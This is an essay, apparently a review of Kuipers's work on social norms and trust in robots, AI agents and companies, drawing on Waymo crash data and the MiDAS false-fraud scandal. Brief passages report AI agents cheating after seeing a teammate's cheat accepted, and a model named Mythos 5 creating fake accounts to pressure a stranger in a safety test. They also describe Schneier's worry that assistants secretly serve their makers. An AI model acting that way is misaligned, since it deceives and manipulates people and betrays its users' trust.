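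This is the basis of Kuipers's complaint about the Moral Machine, an online survey that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. It showed people a self-driving car speeding toward pedestrians on a narrow street. The car could kill the pedestrians or hit a barrier and kill its passengers. The researchers varied the victims' number, age, gender, social class, criminality and species, and used the answers to infer how much respondents valued each feature. Kuipers objects that the story starts too late, when both choices are terrible, and leaves out the point when the car could have slowed down.

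The complaint is a good argument against using the survey to design a car, but it doesn't invalidate the survey as a study of what people prefer when every option is terrible. Slowing down also can't remove every danger without unacceptable delay. The same car would have to drive at about 10 km/h to stop for someone who steps out only 2 m ahead. Applying SN-3 therefore means deciding how much delay passengers should accept to protect pedestrians, and Kuipers says only that driving would become "slightly more conservative".

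### Who should bear the risk?

The strongest reply to Kuipers is that a car distributes risk among road users in every manoeuvre, even if it never meets a dilemma. When it overtakes a cyclist, leaving more room makes the cyclist safer but brings the passengers closer to oncoming traffic. Suppose that over ten million such manoeuvres, a narrow gap would injure 30 cyclists and 10 passengers, while a wide gap would injure 10 cyclists and 20 passengers. Whoever programs the gap chooses between 20 more injured cyclists and 10 more injured passengers.

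Kuipers's norms don't settle that choice. SN-1 allows both gaps because the injuries are accidental. Both could also satisfy SN-2 if a skilled human would injure more people than either. SN-3 doesn't apply because no single manoeuvre presents a dilemma. His advice for emergencies doesn't settle the choice either, since steering to reduce the risk of injury may mean lowering one person's risk by raising another's.

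Kuipers could add another norm, such as a rule about how much room to leave a cyclist. But cyclists and passengers may want different gaps, and choosing between them requires a principle of fairness that SN-1 to SN-3 don't contain. The Moral Machine doesn't provide one either, because its scenarios involved certain death rather than small risks.

### The safety record

People's trust in a robot is poor evidence that the robot deserves it. Kuipers cites an experiment in which people followed a robot's bad advice in an emergency despite signs that it was malfunctioning. Crash records are better evidence, and the best available are for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company.

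The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same four cities from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers used the crash reports that companies must file, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. The full study, *Rise of the machines*, also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often. Other companies don't publish how far their cars drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

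These comparisons don't test SN-2 directly, because ordinary drivers include people who are drunk, drowsy or distracted, and Kuipers asks for a comparison with someone skilled and alert. Waymo's cars probably pass this stricter test too, judging by the company's own figures, which cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average drivers would have had over the same distance, about 3 instead of 58. A skilled and alert human would need a serious-injury crash rate below about a twentieth of the average to do better.

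The same figures give some evidence about how risk is distributed. Waymo counts 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where average drivers would have had 93. It counts 9 that injured cyclists instead of 65, and 8 that injured motorcyclists instead of 43. Its cars have therefore not made passengers safer at the expense of these groups, although the figures can't show whether the remaining risk is fairly divided.

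### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue and ran into the road in front of that car and behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph school zone. The girl had minor injuries.

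Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives the impact speed as under 6 mph. According to the company's own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. The safety board's preliminary report gives no impact speed, but if Waymo's figures are right, the car did better than SN-2 requires.

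But the model puts the human driver in the same place at the same speed, so it leaves out the earlier decision to drive there at that speed. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. Other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles were nearby, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). In that document, NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car had shown "appropriate caution".

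Judging by Waymo's figures, a slightly lower speed would probably have prevented the collision. Braking from 17 mph to 6 mph takes the same distance as braking to a stop from just under 16 mph, because 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9. At 15 mph, which was the speed limit 40 feet back, the car would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had braked equally hard from the same point. This estimate is rough, since a slower car would also have arrived slightly later. A skilled driver passing a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time would expect a child to appear between them. By the standard of SN-3, the car should have been going slower, even though it was below the speed limit.

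SN-3 also requires a robot to learn, and here Waymo's record is worse. Its cars had been passing school buses that were stopped with their red lights flashing. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo said it had updated the software in every affected car by mid-November 2025. But in November 2026 the regulator began to examine whether the update had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened afterwards, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

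Kuipers expected shared software to help people decide quickly whether to trust self-driving cars, because the behaviour of one car is evidence about every other car with the same ethical knowledge. A failed correction also spreads to every car that shares the software, and the new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Crash statistics would miss most of these violations. A car can pass a stopped school bus without hitting anyone and still break a norm that parents rely on when their children cross the road.

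## When we rely on an AI system, do we trust the machine or the company behind it?

When a Waymo car drives past a stopped school bus, people blame Waymo, and nobody expects the car to feel ashamed. Some philosophers and computer scientists conclude that machines can be reliable, but only the people and companies behind them can be trustworthy. Kuipers accepts much of their reasoning, but he thinks companies are artificial agents too, so he holds them to the same standards as robots.

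### Reliance and betrayal

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) separates trust from reliance by how people can reasonably feel when something goes wrong. They are disappointed when a lift breaks down, but feel betrayed when a friend gives away their secret. Ryan borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears the law. They can rely on him, but they don't trust him, because he doesn't act from goodwill or commitment to them. An AI system has no goodwill either, since nothing matters to it, and it can't take responsibility for what it does. Ryan also worries that calling a machine trustworthy shifts blame away from its makers.

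Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, argues that nobody should need to trust an AI system, because engineers can build it so that others can check what it did and how likely it is to do its job. The law deters people because they suffer when they lose liberty, property or status. No machine suffers in that way, so a company could use an AI system with legal personhood, which Bryson calls "the ultimate shell company", to escape its own obligations.

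Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, ask what the public is supposed to trust. Trusting the algorithm requires seeing how it works, trusting the designers requires a code of conduct, and trusting the development process requires standards and certificates. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would call a well-behaved robot safe rather than moral, just as nobody calls lift doors moral for having sensors that stop them closing on people.

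In 2018 Kuipers had already accepted that a robot can follow social norms without being a true moral agent. A society can shut out a robot that breaks its norms. The robot won't care, but its designer, manufacturer and owner will, and he thinks that is enough to hold robots to those norms. In practice this is close to Bryson's position. The remaining disagreement is partly about the meaning of "trust", because Kuipers's definition includes expectations about behaviour alone, which Ryan counts as reliance.

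Ordinary usage supports Kuipers. In *Trustworthy AI*, the philosophers Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion point out that people say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old one. Anyone who denies that this is trust has to explain why people so often call it that. Kelp and Simion hold that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet one's obligations, and *Beyond the algorithm* explains that they derive a machine's obligations from its design and its history of successful performance. Design alone would be a poor source, because a machine built to sell its owner's secrets would then be obliged to sell them. Kuipers's norms avoid this problem because they are based on what the people around the machine want to count on.

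### Is an AI agent like a climbing rope?

In 2023 Kuipers compared trusting an AI's decisions to trusting a climbing rope. A climber checks the rope and then relies on it, without judging its character. He limited the comparison to "the time being" because the decision models in AI systems were still simple. He expected that as the models became more sophisticated, people would judge AI systems more as they judge each other, by ability, benevolence and integrity.

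The comparison with a rope no longer fits AI agents well. Most of the agents in Vaid's experiments cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and very few did after seeing only honest work, whereas a rope's strength doesn't depend on what the next rope does. An agent also chooses its own means. In the AI Security Institute's test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a stranger. A tester therefore needs to know whether an agent will keep to a rule when breaking the rule would help it finish the task. That is a question about something like integrity, and the tester can answer it by watching what the agent does, whether or not the agent feels anything.

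The comparison still holds for responsibility, since neither a rope nor an agent can compensate anyone for harm. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides responsibility among the language model, the business that builds an agent around it, the agent and the agent's owner, and makes the owner ultimately responsible. But a model can't pay damages, and an owner usually can't inspect the model. Bryson would hold either the manufacturer or the operator accountable, so that the law can act against someone able to fix the system.

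### Following a robot through smoke

People can also trust a machine far more than its record justifies. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the experiment Kuipers cites. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room, and it guided half of the 26 volunteers in the main test badly. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* explains that a hidden researcher steered the robot, sometimes taking it into the wrong room and driving it in circles. While the volunteer sat behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and a fire alarm went off. The volunteer opened the door and found the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through. All 26 volunteers followed the robot, including those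 it had guided badly.

The researchers tested worse failures with a few more people. According to Computerworld, five volunteers followed the robot after seeing it break down. When it pointed to a dark room with furniture piled inside, two followed its directions and two stayed beside it instead of leaving.

The researchers acknowledged in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* that the volunteers, mostly students, may have sensed that they were in no danger, or followed the robot out of politeness. *The Development of Overtrust* reports that people did not follow a faulty robot in Robinette's earlier tests in virtual environments. The volunteers may also have trusted the researchers, since a university had put the robot in the building and labelled it an emergency guide. The experiment can't separate trust in the robot from trust in the people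 who provided it.

### Companies as artificial agents

Before he wrote about trust in robots, Kuipers argued in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* (2012) that a large company fits the textbook definition of an intelligent agent. It has goals, makes plans and acts on them by owning property, signing contracts and going to court. Its knowledge is in its documents and its employees' heads, and it reasons through procedures in which people check a proposal against the company's goals. He counts governments, churches and unions as agents of the same kind.

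Kuipers's main evidence that a company is separate from its members is that Apple got rid of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. He argues that this was Apple's decision and not just its managers', because office politics is how a company makes a decision, much as competition between neurons is how a brain settles on one response. In 2023 he added that companies may be clearer examples of artificial decision-makers than AI systems are, because companies can compare several models of a complex situation.

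Kuipers also thinks companies lack a conscience. Social pressure works on people through shame and guilt, which a company can't feel. If trust requires feelings, as Ryan's argument about goodwill suggests, then people can trust a company only by trusting the people in it. Kuipers comes to a similar practical conclusion, that a company should use its members' moral sense and not subordinate it to profit. He has also imagined a company with no human workers or shareholders. Businesses that replace employees with AI agents move in that direction, and each replacement may remove someone who would have objected to a bad decision.

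### What users count on

The second case in *Perspectives on Ethics of AI* concerns the models that internet companies build of individual users. Kuipers lists four norms that people would like to trust:

- **SN-4:** Companies model users' interests from information that users knowingly and voluntarily provide, and advertisers use the models to show them more relevant ads.
- **SN-5:** Apart from marked ads, search results are the system's best attempt to find what the user wants.
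- **SN-6:** Apart from marked ads, a social network shows users a reasonably unbiased sample of their contacts' posts, and treats their own posts the same way.
- **SN-7:** Nobody combines the small pieces of information that a user gives to different parties into an invasive model of that user.

Kuipers says Google and Facebook break all four. They collect far more than people knowingly provide, combine it, and select results to influence behavior beyond shopping. He relies mainly on Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, but adds that he once searched Google for a style of dining-room chair and soon saw ads for it on Facebook in a different browser. His experience illustrates tracking across sites but is not evidence that search results are biased. SN-6 is also hard to apply, because a network that puts close friends first is not showing an unbiased sample, though many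 users would prefer it.

Users formally agree to the collection. However, Kuipers cites an analysis of Nest's "smart" thermostat that found a British customer would have to read at least 13 legal documents to understand everyone's rights and obligations. Counting connected devices and apps, a thousand contracts might apply. Few people could knowingly accept that many terms, so their formal agreement is weak evidence that SN-4 is being followed.

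### Harm from correct models

An accurate model of a person can harm them. Kuipers describes a man who bought a diamond ring online to surprise his girlfriend, but the merchant emailed congratulations to all his Facebook friends. Under a repressive government, exposing someone's political opinions in the same way could get them killed.

The amount of data matters as well. Kuipers is happy for a bookseller to remember what he bought and suggest another book. But a data broker combines purchases with locations, searches and other data, and he doubts that the law should permit this trade without ways to judge brokers and respond when they abuse people's trust. He compares the difference in scale to sanitation, where a lone hiker can pee in the woods without harm but a city of 100,000 needs sewers.

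His political example is Cambridge Analytica, which used Facebook data during the 2016 US presidential election to find people vulnerable to conspiracy theories and show them ads urging them to vote for a particular candidate. Kuipers argues that such ads may change an election even if most people resist them, but he gives no evidence that they changed this one. The company breached SN-7 whether or not the ads worked, because it used people's data in a way they had not expected. He also rejects the defence that Facebook only supplied a neutral tool. In his view, a company that makes it easy and profitable for others to violate people's privacy shares responsibility for the result.

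### Harm from incorrect models: MiDAS

Kuipers's main example of an incorrect model comes from Michigan, his own state. In October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to look for fraud. The system compared workers' reports with their employers' and treated any discrepancy as evidence that the worker had cheated. It sent a letter to the worker's last known address. If no reply came within ten days, it found the worker guilty and imposed penalties with no human review.

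An employer's mistake could therefore make an honest worker look like a fraud, and someone who had moved house could lose the case without knowing about it. Michigan Public (2015) reported that the penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. The agency recorded over 26,000 cases of fraud in 2014, more than five times the yearly average. One of the accused was Carmelita Colvin, a student near Detroit who had lost a job with a cleaning company. According to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, she received a letter saying she owed over $13,000, although she had been eligible for her benefits.

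A review of 22,427 charges found that 93% were wrong. Human involvement reduced the errors but still left a great many. The agency also reviewed about 28,000 cases in which, according to Government Technology, people had played some part. By May 2017 it had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year, according to the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). When the review ended that August, a total of 44,000 people had been falsely accused, according to WCMU's *State unemployment fraud review vindicates over 44-thousand* (2017).

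Claimants had sued the agency in 2015 in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. A 2019 Michigan Supreme Court decision reduced the number who could be paid (State of Michigan, 2022). In July 2022 the same court ruled that falsely accused claimants could seek money from the state (MIRS News), and the two sides settled for $20 million that autumn. A judge gave final approval in January 2024. In *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, Carr (2024) puts the number of plaintiffs at about 3,000, roughly one for every 15 people falsely accused. They were to receive more than the agency had wrongly claimed from them.

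The software did what its designers intended, but their assumption about discrepancies was wrong. Suing MiDAS would have been useless because it owned nothing. The claimants could get money back only from the state, and that took more than eight years.

### A duty of loyalty

In SN-8, Kuipers proposes that an organisation that systematically collects, combines and analyses data about people has a fiduciary duty to use it in their best interest. A fiduciary, such as the manager of a pension fund, must act for the beneficiary and avoid conflicts of interest. Under SN-8, companies could still profit from personalised ads as long as they did not exploit users. They could no longer rely on agreements written to discourage reading, and they would have to ensure that any partner receiving the data protected it at least as well as they did.

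The law professor Jack Balkin had already developed the idea under the name "information fiduciaries". Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If a company earns its money by holding people's attention and selling access to them, its directors can't be loyal to both users and shareholders. Kuipers says that companies design these services to be addictive, so a strict version of SN-8 would threaten much of their business.

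Kuipers partly answers this in his 2012 paper, citing legal scholars who hold that directors may consider employees, customers and the community if they can justify doing so by the shareholders' long-term interests. Many people believe instead that American law requires companies to put shareholders' profits above everything else, and some court decisions support them. In 2010, for example, a Delaware court faulted Craigslist's directors for protecting the company's culture at the expense of a shareholder, eBay.

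That permission is weaker than SN-8. Suppose a company could earn $10 million by selling data in a way that harms its users. Directors could refuse the sale for the shareholders' sake if users would find out and leave. If users would never find out, shareholders' long-term interests would be no reason to refuse, but a fiduciary duty to users still would be. SN-8 therefore needs a law that puts the duty to users first. Directors must already obey other laws that reduce profits, so the conflict that Khan and Pozen describe is a reason to write the priority into the statute, and also a reason to expect companies to resist it.

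Schneier, in *AI and Trust*, warns that AI assistants may be "double agents" that secretly serve the companies controlling them. An assistant might recommend an airline because it has the best deal, or because the airline paid the AI company. Schneier wants the company to owe the user a legal duty like a doctor's or a lawyer's, since the assistant can't bear that duty itself. The duty may matter more for assistants than for search engines, because an assistant can learn more about its user and act on the user's behalf.

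An AI system's loyalty to its users would not protect other people. The software maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressured was not its user, and an assistant that served its owner faithfully could still cheat a stranger. People who are not users would need norms such as SN-1, which forbids a robot from deliberately harming anyone, and someone to hold to account when a machine breaks those norms.

### Who shares in the gains?

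The chapter's third case is about the wealth companies control. Under SN-9, everyone who contributes to a joint effort will get a share of what it produces. Kuipers earlier uses the Ultimatum Game to show that people will give up money to punish an unfair division, and he fears that workers who feel cheated will likewise accept losses to punish their society.

Kuipers writes that for several decades after the Second World War, the pay of a typical American worker rose about as fast as productivity, the value produced per hour of work. Typical pay levelled off in the mid-1970s while productivity kept rising. Kuipers connects this change with the economist Milton Friedman's argument that a company's managers are responsible only to its shareholders. He leaves out that Friedman also required managers to obey the law and ordinary ethical custom. The timing doesn't show that Friedman's idea held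 wages down, since trade, technology and weaker unions could also have done so.

The pay figures are disputed as well. In *Did Wages Reflect Growth in Productivity?* (2008), the economist Martin Feldstein found that average hourly compensation, including benefits, grew at about the same rate as productivity between 1970 and 2006 if one adjusts both for inflation in the same way. But an average can rise even when a typical worker's pay does not. If nine people earn $50,000 and one earns $550,000, their average is $100,000. If the top earner's pay rises to $1.55 million and nobody else gets a raise, the average doubles. Feldstein's result is therefore compatible with Kuipers's complaint, though it weakens the claim that shareholders took the gains from employees as a whole.

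Kuipers hopes companies will see that fair pay is in their own long-term interest. In 2012 he repeated the story that Henry Ford paid his workers far above the going rate so that they could afford his cars. But workers spend only a small part of a raise on their own employer's products, so most of the extra sales go to other companies. Each employer does better if the others pay the higher wages, which is the same problem as in the Public Goods Game.

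Kuipers's main proposal is to use part of the growing wealth from automation to subsidise useful work that earns no profit, because people need meaningful work as well as an income. This wouldn't depend on employers' generosity. His examples include raising one's own children, teaching and looking after a neighbourhood park. Professional childcare is hard to fund through fees alone. If a carer earns $20 an hour and looks after four toddlers, wages alone cost $5 per child per hour, or $11,250 a year for 45 hours a week over 50 weeks. Without a subsidy, a centre can charge more than many parents can afford, pay its carers less or give each carer more children.

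He wants a market-based system to distribute the subsidies, but he doesn't design one or say who would decide which work deserves support. He expects the politics to be the hardest part. The proposal also fills a gap in SN-9, which entitles only those who contribute to a share. Someone replaced by a machine no longer contributes to what it produces, so the norm as he words it gives them no claim to the proceeds. A subsidised job would let them contribute again, but people who can't work would still need another claim to a share.
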